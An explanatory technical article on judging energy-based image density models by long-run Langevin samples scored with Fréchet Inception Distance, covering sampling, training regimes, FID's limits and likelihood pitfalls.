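# Fréchet Inception Distance on long-run samples as a test of density models

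## What is a density model, and what are long-run samples?

A density model is a statistical model that assigns a probability density to every possible data point. For images, that means every possible grid of pixel values, including television static. Researchers fit the model to a set of examples and hope that it gives most of its probability to things that resemble them. It is hard to check whether it does. One rough check is to run a sampling algorithm on the model for a very long time and compare the resulting images, called long-run samples, with real ones using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which falls as two sets of images grow more alike. Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed this check in *EBM Life Cycle* and called it an "appropriate, if rough, measure" of success.

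### The energy-based form

Hill and colleagues work with energy-based models (EBMs), which have the form

$$p(x) = \frac{\exp(-U(x))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int \exp(-U(x))\,dx.$$

Here $x$ is an image, written as a list of numbers, and $U(x)$ is its energy, a single number that a neural network computes from the image. Images with lower energy have higher density. The exponential keeps the density positive, and the normalising constant $Z$ makes the total probability equal to one.

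The density depends only on differences in energy. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) notes that adding the same constant to every energy leaves the density unchanged, because the numerator and $Z$ are multiplied by the same factor. The ratio of two densities is $p(a)/p(b) = \exp(U(b) - U(a))$, so an image whose energy is 3 lower than another's is about 20 times as dense, whatever the value of $Z$.

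Computing $Z$ exactly is infeasible. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible brightness levels, so the sum runs over about $10^{7398}$ possible images. Estimating it from random images hardly helps, because nearly all of them are static and the few regions that dominate the sum almost never come up. Habring, Holler and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-based models for inverse imaging problems*, call the integral for $Z$ numerically infeasible at the sizes that occur in imaging.

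Training an ordinary EBM doesn't determine its normalising constant, but some density models avoid this problem. Normalising flows restrict the network's structure so that the density is normalised. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, keep the energy form but train the network on images at every noise level. At the highest level the distribution is almost Gaussian, so the constant has a formula. A second training objective keeps the total probability the same across noise levels, which lets the known constant determine the one for clean images.

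### Density and probability mass

Density is defined at each point, and the probability mass of a region is the density integrated over that region. The mass determines how often samples land there. In two or three dimensions, the densest region usually holds much of the mass, but in thousands of dimensions it may not.

The standard example is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one in each of 3,072 dimensions. Its density peaks at the origin and falls as $\exp(-r^2/2)$ with distance $r$. The volume available at distance $r$ grows as $r^{d-1}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The mass at distance $r$ is therefore proportional to

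$$r^{d-1}\exp(-r^2/2),$$

which peaks at $\sqrt{d-1}$, here about 55.4. *SunBURST* (2026), a paper on estimating high-dimensional integrals, gives the spread around that peak as about 0.7 whatever the dimension, so nearly every sample lies between 53 and 58 units from the origin. The density at the origin is some $10^{667}$ times the density out there, and yet samples essentially never land near it.

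Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, consider such a Gaussian centred on the all-grey image, which has the highest density even though samples never look grey. They suspect that trained networks behave similarly. A model of small clothing pictures gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, but nobody observed it producing one. Another model, Glow, trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher density to pictures of house numbers than to its own training set, though its samples never looked like house numbers.

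The thin-shell picture does not carry over exactly to real images. In the model that Guth and colleagues trained on 64 by 64 photographs, log-probabilities cover a broad range, with sparse images at the top and densely textured ones at the bottom. Volume rises almost exactly as fast as density falls, so the mass is spread over many density levels. As in the Gaussian case, though, knowing the density at chosen points reveals little about where the mass is. Samples are more informative, because a fair sample lands in each region with probability equal to that region's mass.

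### Langevin dynamics and the steady state

Drawing a fair sample from an EBM directly is usually impossible, so researchers turn to Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which approaches the distribution through many small random steps. The usual choice for images is Langevin dynamics:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\nabla U(x_k) + \varepsilon z_k.$$

The image after $k$ steps is $x_k$. The gradient $\nabla U(x_k)$ points in the direction in which the energy rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the image toward lower energy. The step size is $\varepsilon$, and $z_k$ is Gaussian noise drawn independently for each pixel value at each step. $Z$ does not appear because it is a constant, so its gradient is zero.

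The update needs both terms. Without the noise, it is gradient descent, which moves to the bottom of the nearest energy basin. For the Gaussian above, that point is the origin, where there is almost no probability mass. The noise pushes the chain outward until it balances the pull of the gradient, about 55 units from the origin.

A steady state is a distribution that one more step leaves unchanged. Habring and colleagues prove that in the limit of infinitely small steps, the model's own distribution $p$ is the only steady state, and that a chain approaches it exponentially fast if the energy is strongly convex (shaped like a single bowl). Image energies have many basins, so the speed guarantee does not apply to them.

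Real steps have a finite size, which shifts the steady state a little. For the Gaussian, the gradient is $x$, so each step multiplies the current position by $1-\varepsilon^2/2$ and adds noise, and the variance settles at $1/(1-\varepsilon^2/4)$ instead of 1. The samples end up about 64 units from the origin with $\varepsilon = 1$ and 55.5 units with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The smaller step is accurate enough for most purposes, but the chain moves far more slowly.

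A Metropolis–Hastings step removes this error. It treats the Langevin update as a proposal $v$ and accepts it with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\big(U(x)-U(v)\big)\,\frac{q(v,x)}{q(x,v)}\right\},$$

where $q(x,v)$ is the density of proposing $v$ from $x$. After a rejection the chain stays at $x$ for that step. $Z$ cancels again, and $p$ becomes an exact steady state. The price is that large steps meet constant rejection and the chain hardly moves; Habring and colleagues pass on the advice to aim for roughly one acceptance in four. Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, report that most authors skip the correction when $\varepsilon$ is small.

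A small step and the correction don't ensure that a chain reaches every mode in a reasonable time. A mode is a region of high density surrounded by low density. To leave one, a chain has to climb an energy barrier, and the noise rarely carries it far uphill. A chain mixes if it moves among all the modes and spends the right share of its time in each. Suppose a model puts 90% of its mass on cats and 10% on dogs, and someone starts half the chains in each mode. If no chain crosses, half the samples will be dogs however long the run, even though each chain looks settled.

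*Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports that chains on image models usually fail to mix. The 2020 paper still counts long chains as approximate steady-state samples if they start from suitable images, arguing that these images already cover the modes and that each chain follows $p$ within its own neighbourhood.

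### Training, and where the chains start

Sampling is also part of how an EBM learns. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to minimise the average of $-\log p(x) = U(x) + \log Z$ over real images. The derivative of $\log Z$ looks hopeless, but differentiating under the integral turns it into an average over the model's own samples:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\log Z = -\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\frac{\partial U}{\partial \theta}\right].$$

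Each weight update then lowers the energy of a batch of real images and raises the energy of a batch of model samples. Where the model assigns too much probability, its samples outnumber real images on average, so the energy there goes up. If the model's distribution equals that of the data, the two changes cancel on average and learning stops.

Each training update should use samples from the steady state of the current model. Hill and colleagues use 250,000 updates for their density models, and running a fresh chain of 50,000 steps for each would take too much computation. Training therefore relies on short chains, and the results depend heavily on where those chains start.

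- **Noise.** Every chain begins from random pixels. Nijkamp and colleagues' 2019 paper used between 5 and 100 steps and obtained realistic faces, from what it nonetheless called "a wrong sampler of a wrong model". The same recipe makes new images after training. Reaching the steady state this way is expensive: the 2020 paper put the cost at about 20,000 steps per update.
- **Data.** Every chain begins from a real image, a practice that Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002 as contrastive divergence. The chain starts where the mass ought to be. If the Langevin noise is too weak, though, the chain simply slides to lower energy, and training flattens $U$ towards a constant.
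- **A stored bank.** "Persistent" training keeps the images from earlier updates and resumes from them. Nijkamp and colleagues stored 10,000 images in the 2020 experiments and ran 100 of them for 500 steps at each update. When the weights change slowly, many short runs add up to one long chain. Hill and colleagues found that stored images get stuck and develop lasting defects, and that a bank cannot represent a dataset as varied as ImageNet.
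- **A generator network.** A second network turns random numbers into an image in one pass, and the chain refines it. In cooperative training the generator learns to imitate the refined images. If its output lacks variety, a short chain cannot supply any.

It is common to mix stored images with fresh ones. Hill and colleagues replace stored images at random with new ones from a generator, which they call rejuvenation. With 100 sampling steps per weight update and a 5% chance of replacement, an image lasts 2,000 steps on average. For density modelling, they keep two banks of images. A fresh image stays in the first bank for 50,000 to 75,000 steps, then moves to the second, which supplies the samples for weight updates. They also cut the learning rate sharply late in training, so that images produced with slightly older weights are still approximate samples from the current model.

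### Short-run, mid-run and long-run samples

Hill and colleagues sort samples by the length of the chain. Short-run samples come after about 20 to 200 steps, and people use them to generate pictures. Mid-run samples come after about 1,000 to 3,000 steps, and people use them to defend image classifiers, since a chain of that length can remove an attacker's tampering while leaving the subject recognisable. Long-run samples come after 50,000 steps or more and are the ones relevant to the density.

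The boundaries are conventions, and the best short-run samples of 32 by 32 photographs in the same paper took 350 steps. The Gaussian still gives a sense of the scale. At a step size of 0.01, which Hill and colleagues use to train their long-run models, a chain on the standard Gaussian keeps 99% of its starting position after 200 steps, 86% after 3,000 and 8% after 50,000. Real energies are steeper in some directions, which speeds the chain up, and have barriers in others, which can slow it down without limit. Still, a short-run sample depends on its starting point as much as on $U$.

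Short chains remain the norm for image generation. Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026), in *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, train a 609-million-parameter model with chains of 40 steps and generate images with chains of 60. Extending the chains towards 120 steps gave sharper, more typical images of each class but less variety.

Someone who only wants pictures can stop there, even though most EBMs that produce good ones in 100 steps have an unrealistic steady state. Other uses need the density to be right. One is spotting unfamiliar inputs. Lee and colleagues use the energy as a warning score and separate ImageNet photographs from four other collections with an average AUROC of 0.717 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect), against 0.598 for the best of three diffusion models. High density alone does not show that an input is familiar, as the house numbers show,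 so Nalisnick and colleagues flag a batch of inputs when its average log-density is either unusually high or unusually low. A second use is restoring corrupted images, such as blurred photographs or medical scans. Bayes' rule combines the density, which describes how plausible each clean image is beforehand, with the measurement. Sampling from the result gives both a restoration and a measure of its uncertainty, and a wrong density distorts both. The third use is grouping data without labels. In their 2020 paper, Nijkamp and colleagues took a model of flower photographs with a realistic steady state, collected images from the bottoms of its energy basins, and put two in the same group if a chain could travel between them with a slight added pull towards the target. The groups corresponded to recognisable kinds of flower picture. Earlier EBMs could not be used this way because their lowest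 basins held images that looked nothing like the data.

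## How is FID calculated, and what does it measure?

FID compares the set of images from a long sampling run with a set of real images, using averages of the features that a pretrained classifier computes for each image. It compares whole sets because a good model produces new images rather than copies of real ones, so matching images one by one would not help.

### The computation

The classifier is Inception-v3, which researchers trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. It takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so the first step is to resize every image to those dimensions. A 32 by 32 picture grows about ninefold on each side. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, cite earlier work in which poor resizing and JPEG compression changed FID by about as much as the improvements that papers were claiming. Both sets of images therefore need the same processing.

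The network then processes each image through its last pooling layer, just before it would assign a category. The input to that layer is an 8 by 8 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. Pooling averages each of these numbers over the 64 positions, leaving 2,048 features per image. Each feature responds to some kind of visual pattern, but the averaging discards where in the image the pattern was. No feature is negative, because the network replaces negative values with zero before averaging.

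Next come the statistics. For each set, the mean $\mu$ is the list of 2,048 feature averages. The covariance $\Sigma$ is a 2,048 by 2,048 table. Its diagonal holds each feature's variance, and the other entries record how strongly two features rise and fall together. Counting each pair once, that comes to about 2.1 million numbers per set, and the rest of the calculation uses nothing else. With $r$ for real images and $g$ for generated ones, the score is

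$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

The mean term, $\|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2$, is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of averages. The rest of the formula is the covariance term. The trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal of a matrix, so $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_r)$ is the total variance of the real features. The square root of a matrix is a matrix that gives the original when multiplied by itself. If both covariances equal $\Sigma$, the square root of their product is also $\Sigma$, and the covariance term is zero.

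When the features are uncorrelated in both sets, the covariance term reduces to the squared difference between the two standard deviations, summed over features. Differences in correlation also raise the score. For example, suppose two features have the same means in both sets and variance one, but are uncorrelated in the real images and have a correlation of 0.8 in the generated ones. The FID is then 0.42, even though each feature's mean and variance match.

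With a single feature, the whole formula is

$$(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2.$$

If real features are distributed as $N(0,1)$ and generated features as $N(1,4)$, where the second number is the variance, the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations differ by 1, so the FID is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$.

### Why it is a distance between Gaussians

Dowson and Landau (1982), in *The Fréchet distance between multivariate normal distributions*, derived this formula 35 years before its use on generated images. It is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two Gaussians. Any way of moving probability mass to turn one distribution into the other has a total, which is the sum of each bit of mass times the square of the distance it moves. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is the smallest such total.

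Between two Gaussians, the cheapest plan is a linear map, which Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, write out for any number of features. With one feature it is

$$T(x) = \mu_g + \frac{\sigma_g}{\sigma_r}(x - \mu_r),$$

which shifts the centre and stretches the spread. In the example above, $T(x) = 1 + 2x$. A point at $x$ moves by $1 + x$, and the average of $(1+x)^2$ over a standard normal is 2, as before. Because the score is a squared distance, an FID of 4 is twice as far from the data as an FID of 1.

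Inception features are not Gaussian, so it matters what the formula gives for other distributions. Any plan that pairs real features $X$ with generated features $Y$ has an average cost of

$$\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^2 = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_r) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_g) - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}(K),$$

where $K$ is the covariance between $X$ and $Y$ under that pairing. The cheapest plan makes $\mathrm{Tr}(K)$ as large as possible. The trace of the matrix root in the FID formula is the largest value that the two covariances permit, whatever the shape of the distributions. Two Gaussians always reach it and other pairs usually don't, so for them the formula gives a lower bound on the true squared distance. *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (2020) credits this bound to Gelbrich (1990). Sampling error aside, a large FID therefore proves that the two sets of features differ by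 at least that much. A small one leaves open how much they differ.

### What Heusel and colleagues wanted it for

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID to judge generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. A GAN produces samples but no density, so it cannot be judged by likelihood. The paper was mainly about a new training rule, and FID provided a way to show that the rule helped. The popular measure at the time, the Inception Score, rises when the classifier assigns each generated image confidently to one category and the whole set covers many categories, but it does not compare the generated images with real ones.

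Heusel and colleagues started from the fact that two distributions are equal exactly when every function in a rich enough family, such as the polynomials, has the same average under both. They applied polynomials to Inception features instead of raw pixels and, "for practical reasons", kept only the first two moments, the mean and the covariance. They then assumed a Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so it adds the least extra structure. They did not first establish that the features were Gaussian. Their protocol compared all the training images with 50,000 generated ones, a number that is still common.

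To test FID, Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, in six ways. They added Gaussian noise, blurred the pictures, covered parts with black rectangles, swirled them, turned random pixels black or white, and replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the faces with ImageNet pictures. FID rose with every increase in all six kinds of damage, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved the wrong way. Heusel and colleagues describe this as agreement with human judgment, though they compared FID with the level of damage, not with people's ratings.

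The replacement test comes closest to testing whether FID detects misplaced probability mass, because it replaces a known share of the images with ones that don't belong. But the smallest share was a quarter, and the replacements were pictures of a completely different kind. Detecting that a density model puts 2% of its mass on slightly wrong faces would be much harder.

### What two moments miss

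A feature that is −1 or +1 with equal probability has mean 0 and variance 1, the same as a standard normal. FID's formula therefore gives a distance of 0 between them, although the true squared Wasserstein-2 distance is about 0.40. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues, 2021) plots five distributions with the same mean and variance: a Gaussian, a uniform, a Laplace and two mixtures with two humps each. The FID between every pair is 0. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) proves that for any distribution with nonzero variance, there is a different distribution at FID 0. If the original is not Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is an example, and if it is Gaussian, one can construct a non-Gaussian distribution that matches its mean and covariance.

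In practice, the features are not Gaussian. Luzi and colleagues tested each of the 2,048 features on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and every one failed a normality test. With that many images, even a trivial departure fails, so this result is weak evidence of how large the departures are. *TREND* (2021) provides better evidence, reporting an average kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 28.6 after setting aside the cut-off at zero, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) found that random projections of the features, each a weighted sum of all 2,048, are also non-Gaussian.

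FID uses only the means and covariances of the two sets of features, so it can miss differences in their skew, tails and number of clusters. It therefore may not reflect the full distance between them.

Chen started from random noise and adjusted 512 small images to match the Inception mean and covariance of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 of held-out real photographs. Both sets were small, which inflates FID. The held-out photographs differed from the reference set by chance, while the noise images had been fitted to it.

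The result of a second experiment is harder to attribute to small sample sizes. Chen built a two-humped set of fake features with the same mean and covariance as real features from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 photographs. With 2,000 samples, the fake features had an FID of 24.5, compared with 24.3 for real ones. With 25,000 samples, the scores were 2.00 and 1.99. More data lowered both scores without separating them. Chen's own statistic, which uses similarities between individual samples, rejected the fake features in all 20 trials with 2,000 samples.

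These examples were deliberately built to fool FID, and a Markov chain is unlikely to produce noise with exactly the right 2.1 million statistics by chance. The risk is greater when FID becomes a training target. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a generator directly on the Fréchet distance and reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet, lower than the 1.68 that real validation photographs score against the same training set. The generated pictures are still clearly distinguishable from photographs. A density model whose designers never optimised FID is less exposed to this problem, although using FID to choose between training checkpoints would be a mild form of optimising it.

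### Misplaced mass

FID uses averages over the whole set of images, so the score depends on the proportions of different kinds of images as well as on which images appear. This is why FID has any bearing on probability mass. For example, suppose a feature has mean 0 for cats and 5 for dogs, with variance 1 within each group. If the real data are 90% cats and 10% dogs, and the samples are half cats and half dogs, the Fréchet distance on that feature is 4.79, even though every sample is a realistic cat or dog.

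The case that matters most for a density model is one where most of the mass is right and some of it is far away. Suppose the real feature is a standard normal. In the samples, 90% follow the same distribution and the other 10% sit 5 units away with the same spread. The sample mean is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The variance is the original 1 plus 0.9 × 0.1 × 25 = 2.25 from the gap between the groups, which makes 3.25, or a standard deviation of 1.80. The distance is therefore

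$$0.5^2 + (1.80 - 1)^2 = 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89.$$

If every sample is instead shifted by 0.95 and the shape of the distribution stays the same, the covariance term is zero and the mean term is about 0.9, so the FID is the same as in the previous example.

An FID of 0.89 is equally consistent with both failures, although they are very different for anyone interested in the density. In one, a tenth of the model's probability belongs to images that may look nothing like the data. In the other, every image is slightly off, perhaps a little too dark, and a small correction would fix them all.

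Reporting the mean and covariance terms separately would distinguish these two cases, since the shift leaves the covariance term at zero. But it would not show whether there is a separate group of bad samples. A single Gaussian with mean 0.5 and variance 3.25 has no such group, yet it has the same mean and variance as the 90/10 mixture, so both terms are the same.

Small amounts of misplaced mass are also easy to overlook. If 1% of the samples sit 5 units away instead of 10%, the score falls from 0.89 to 0.016, a factor of about 55. For a small share $f$ at distance $D$, the score is roughly

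$$f^2\left(D^2 + \frac{D^4}{4}\right),$$

so cutting the share in half cuts the score to about a quarter. Distance works the other way: a stray 1% at 20 units scores 1.5. FID is thus fairly good at exposing a few wildly wrong images and poor at exposing a few moderately wrong ones.

FID also doesn't distinguish too little variety from too much. If the real data has a standard deviation of 1, samples with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 both score 0.25. Chen tested this on real Inception features by moving them towards or away from their mean. Shrinking the spread by 20% and widening it by 10% gave nearly the same FID. With 2,500 images per set, features shrunk by 10% had the lowest FID, 19.43, compared with 19.50 for unaltered features, so losing some variety slightly improved the score.

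### Sets, scales and baselines

Dufour and colleagues stress that FID is a property of a whole set of images, not of a single image. Ten thousand copies of one flawless photograph would score very badly, because their features would have zero covariance, making the covariance term equal to the total variance of the real features.

Image quality and FID can move in opposite directions. Lee and Kim compared the output of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, with COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. When the model took more sampling steps, its pictures improved according to ImageReward, which scores images individually, but FID got worse. Most of the increase in FID came from a drift towards simple pictures of one subject, while COCO's scenes are cluttered. This is a defect of FID for judging how attractive pictures are, but a test of whether a model spreads its probability the way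 the data do should penalize the wrong mix of scenes.

FID has no absolute scale. It is measured in squared feature units, so doubling every feature would quadruple it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, calling FID "not scale invariant". Fixing the network fixes the units, but what a given score means still depends on the dataset and the number of images. In *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025), two independent collections of real embryo photographs scored 14.71 against each other, with about 1,000 images per calculation. *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* (2026) reports a score of 2.31 between sets of real chest X-rays, with 10,000 samples. A generator's score of 10 would therefore look excellent on the embryo data but poor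 on the X-rays.

A model's FID is easier to interpret alongside a baseline FID computed between two sets of real images. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) computes this baseline between training and validation images. Its generated images come close to the baseline on simple datasets, such as small pictures of clothing, but score much worse on chest X-rays. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) uses two baselines, one between two batches of the same class and another between healthy and diseased scans. The second indicates roughly how large a score a real medical difference produces. Yang and colleagues divide the generator's score by that of real validation images, so a ratio of 1 means the generated images score the same as the real ones.

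A baseline has to use the same number of images, the same resizing and the same reference set as the model's score. If the reference set is the training set, an exact copy of it scores 0, so a model that had memorised its data would score better than any held-out photographs. Comparing the samples with held-out images as well makes memorisation easier to notice.

Small FID gaps between two models should also be compared with the variation due to chance. Dufour and colleagues trained the same image generator 25 times with different random seeds and drew ten sets of samples from each. The scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. Drawing new samples from a fixed model changed FID by about 0.4% (one standard deviation), and retraining changed it by about 1.3%, so they advise treating any gap below 1.3% as inconclusive. Their generators did not rely on long Markov chains. Chains that get stuck in different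 places could well add more variation, so 1.3% is probably too low a threshold for long-run FID.

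## Why judge a density model by long-run samples?

FID can compare any two sets of images, but long-run samples are useful for testing a density model because, with an exact sampler, the share that falls in a region estimates the model's probability mass there. If 30% of the samples are garish blocks of colour, the model puts about 30% of its mass on such images. Photographs almost never look like that, so the model's density is wrong.

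This kind of test can work even if the chain never reaches its steady state. If the model's density matched the data exactly, real images would already follow the steady-state distribution, and chains started from them would keep that distribution for any number of steps. So if the images drift in a consistent direction by more than the small error that finite steps introduce, the density does not match the data. Long runs make this drift easier to detect because each step moves an image only slightly. They also bring the samples closer to the model, since the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the chain's distribution to the model's never grows as the chain gets longer, as Nijkamp and colleagues (2019) note.

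Realistic long-run samples don't show that a model's density is accurate. A model trained on images of cats and dogs can produce them even if it puts all its mass on cats or gets the ratio of cats to dogs wrong. FID can detect some of these errors, but it can miss them if the chains never leave the modes they started in.

### Likelihood and the one-percent model

The usual measure of a density model is its average log-likelihood, the mean of $\log p(x)$ over real images the model did not train on. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) still describes it as the de facto standard for image models. Researchers usually report it in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of pixel values. Lower scores are better, and a model that treats every possible image as equally likely scores 8.

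Pixel values are whole numbers, so a continuous density could reach an arbitrarily high likelihood by putting narrow spikes on them. To prevent this, researchers add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each value. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows that the average negative log-likelihood of the noisy images, in bits, is an upper bound on the average number of bits a compression program built on the model would need for the originals.

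The same paper has the main argument against relying on likelihood, which it credits to van den Oord and Dambre. Take a model $p$ with an excellent likelihood and a terrible model $q$, such as one that produces only static. Mix them:

$$m(x) = 0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x).$$

Anyone who samples from $m$ gets static 99 times out of 100. But $q(x)$ is never negative, so at every image

$$\log m(x) \ge \log p(x) - \log 100.$$

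The log-likelihood falls by at most 4.61 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). On a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 pixel values, that is about 0.002 bits per dimension.

Differences between real models are far larger. *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compares two diffusion models on CIFAR-10 that score 2.64 and 3.21 bits per dimension, a gap of about 1,200 nats. The paper reports scores to two decimals, as is common, so a loss of 0.002 bits per dimension would usually disappear in the rounding. A model that kept just one part in 1.8 billion of its mass on the good density would lose only 0.01 bits per dimension.

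The loss is so small because likelihood depends only on the density at real images, and mass elsewhere matters only because the total must be one. Moving 99% of the mass to static divides the density at each real image by 100, which lowers the image's log-likelihood by 4.61 nats. This drop is the same for larger images, while the log-likelihood grows with the number of pixels.

If a model puts a share $f$ of its mass on junk, meaning images that never occur in reality, its average log-likelihood is at least $-\log(1-f)$ below the best possible value. To show from the likelihood that less than half the mass is junk, a researcher would need to know that the model is within $\log 2$ of the best possible value. That is one bit for the whole image, or 0.0003 bits per dimension. Nobody knows the best possible value for photographs to that precision.

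The mixture is an artificial example, and trained models may not look like it. Theis and colleagues give one reason to expect something similar. They fitted a single round Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians by maximising likelihood. Because this avoids giving any data point an extremely small probability, the fitted Gaussian covered a lot of empty space between the clusters. Hill and colleagues go further and argue that the artificial mixture is a fair description of most EBMs, which have shallow basins around realistic images and much deeper ones around unrealistic images. They also ran chains of 100,000 steps on Glow, a normalizing flow trained by maximising the exact likelihood. The images became oversaturated even though the chains started from real CIFAR-10 photographs.

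### Good samples from a bad density

Samples can mislead in the opposite direction. Theis and colleagues describe a model that stores the $N$ training images $x_n$ and adds a little noise to one of them:

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathcal{N}(x;\, x_n,\, \varepsilon^2 I).$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the samples are as good as photographs, but a new photograph has a very low likelihood because it is many multiples of $\varepsilon$ from every stored one. For example, suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, and the nearest stored picture differs from the new one by about 0.1 per value. The model then needs about 75 bits per dimension, compared with 8 for the model that treats all images as equally likely.

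This model would also pass a long-run test, since its steady state consists of near-copies of real images. Such copies are hard to detect. Theis and colleagues found that shifting a CIFAR-10 image by two pixels was enough to change its nearest training image, so a model that stores shifted copies could pass the usual nearest-neighbor check.

They also combine the two constructions by replacing the terrible model in the mixture with the stored images. Then 99% of the samples look real, and the log-likelihood still falls by at most 4.61 nats. So good likelihood and realistic long-run samples together do not prove that a density is right.

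A more common problem for EBMs is that the pictures people look at come from short chains. Nijkamp and colleagues (2020) trained an EBM on photographs of flowers, using 100 Langevin steps from random noise for each weight update. A fresh 100-step chain from noise gives a realistic flower, but long chains started from real photographs turned the flowers into oversaturated images with much lower energy than the data. These long chains included the Metropolis–Hastings correction, so the error from finite step size cannot explain the drift.

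Low energy alone would not have shown where the probability mass is, since a region can be very dense and still hold almost none of it. The chains are better evidence because they include the random noise and still go to the oversaturated images. Nijkamp and colleagues saw the same failure in long chains on other groups' models, including a 2019 EBM of ImageNet, and concluded that it affected every earlier EBM of this type.

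Nijkamp and colleagues also trained models on two-dimensional toy data, where they could plot the whole learned density and compare it with the true one. Samples from short chains started from noise had the right distribution, but the learned density was much too concentrated, with a narrow peak in the plot. They think the same error appears as oversaturated images in high dimensions.

### Convergent and non-convergent training

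To explain how a training method can produce good samples but a bad density, Nijkamp and colleagues distinguish two things that can happen at each weight update.

When real images have lower average energy than the samples, the training update tends to make the energy steeper. When the samples have lower average energy, the update tends to flatten it. Stable training alternates between steepening and flattening, and the difference between the two averages fluctuates around zero after a few updates. Training is *convergent* if, after an initial period, the samples at every update come from approximately the model's own distribution, and *non-convergent* otherwise.

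Training stability and convergence are largely independent. A non-convergent run can be perfectly stable and produce excellent short-run samples, so neither the training curve nor those samples would reveal the problem. Only convergence determines whether the steady-state samples are realistic.

In non-convergent training from noise, the network learns a slope of just the right steepness. Let $v$ be the average size of the energy gradient along a chain, $L$ the number of steps and $R$ the typical distance from random noise to a real image. Each step moves the image by about $\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}v$, and training adjusts $v$ until

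$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,v\,L \approx R.$$

The chain travels almost in a straight line and reaches something like a photograph at step $L$. Using more steps does not help, because each step becomes proportionally shorter. If the chain runs past step $L$ after training, it continues downhill into regions that no training sample reached, so no update raised the energy there.

Training with steady-state samples would quickly correct a model that puts 99% of its mass on junk, because 99% of the samples in the next update would be junk. This error would dominate the training signal, even though it lowers the log-likelihood by only 4.61 nats.

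The 2019 paper explains why the short-run pictures are good anyway. Learning stops when the average of $\partial U/\partial\theta$ is the same for the short-run samples as for real images. In the simplest case, the network's features $h(x)$ are fixed and training adjusts only the weights on them. The stopping condition is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{short-run}}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[h(x)].$$

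Short-run samples match the data's average for every feature, but the model's density generally does not. Nijkamp and colleagues therefore kept the sampler and discarded the density. FID also compares averages of network features, though from a different network, so it is not surprising that short-run samples can do well on it.

The remedy in the 2020 paper is mostly a matter of sampling carefully:

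- **Noise.** The Langevin noise has to stay on, with a step size that roughly matches the spread of the data in its narrowest direction. For 32 by 32 images with pixel values from −1 to 1, about 0.015 worked. With enough noise, the energy gradient has to balance it, as it would in a correct density.
- **Chains.** Training uses the stored bank of images described earlier, which starts out as noise.
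- **Learning rate.** Plain stochastic gradient descent with a rate of 0.0005 replaces Adam, a popular optimiser that seemed to interfere with learning a realistic steady state.

As far as Nijkamp and colleagues knew, the resulting models were the first EBMs to use a convolutional network as the energy and produce realistic-looking long-run samples.

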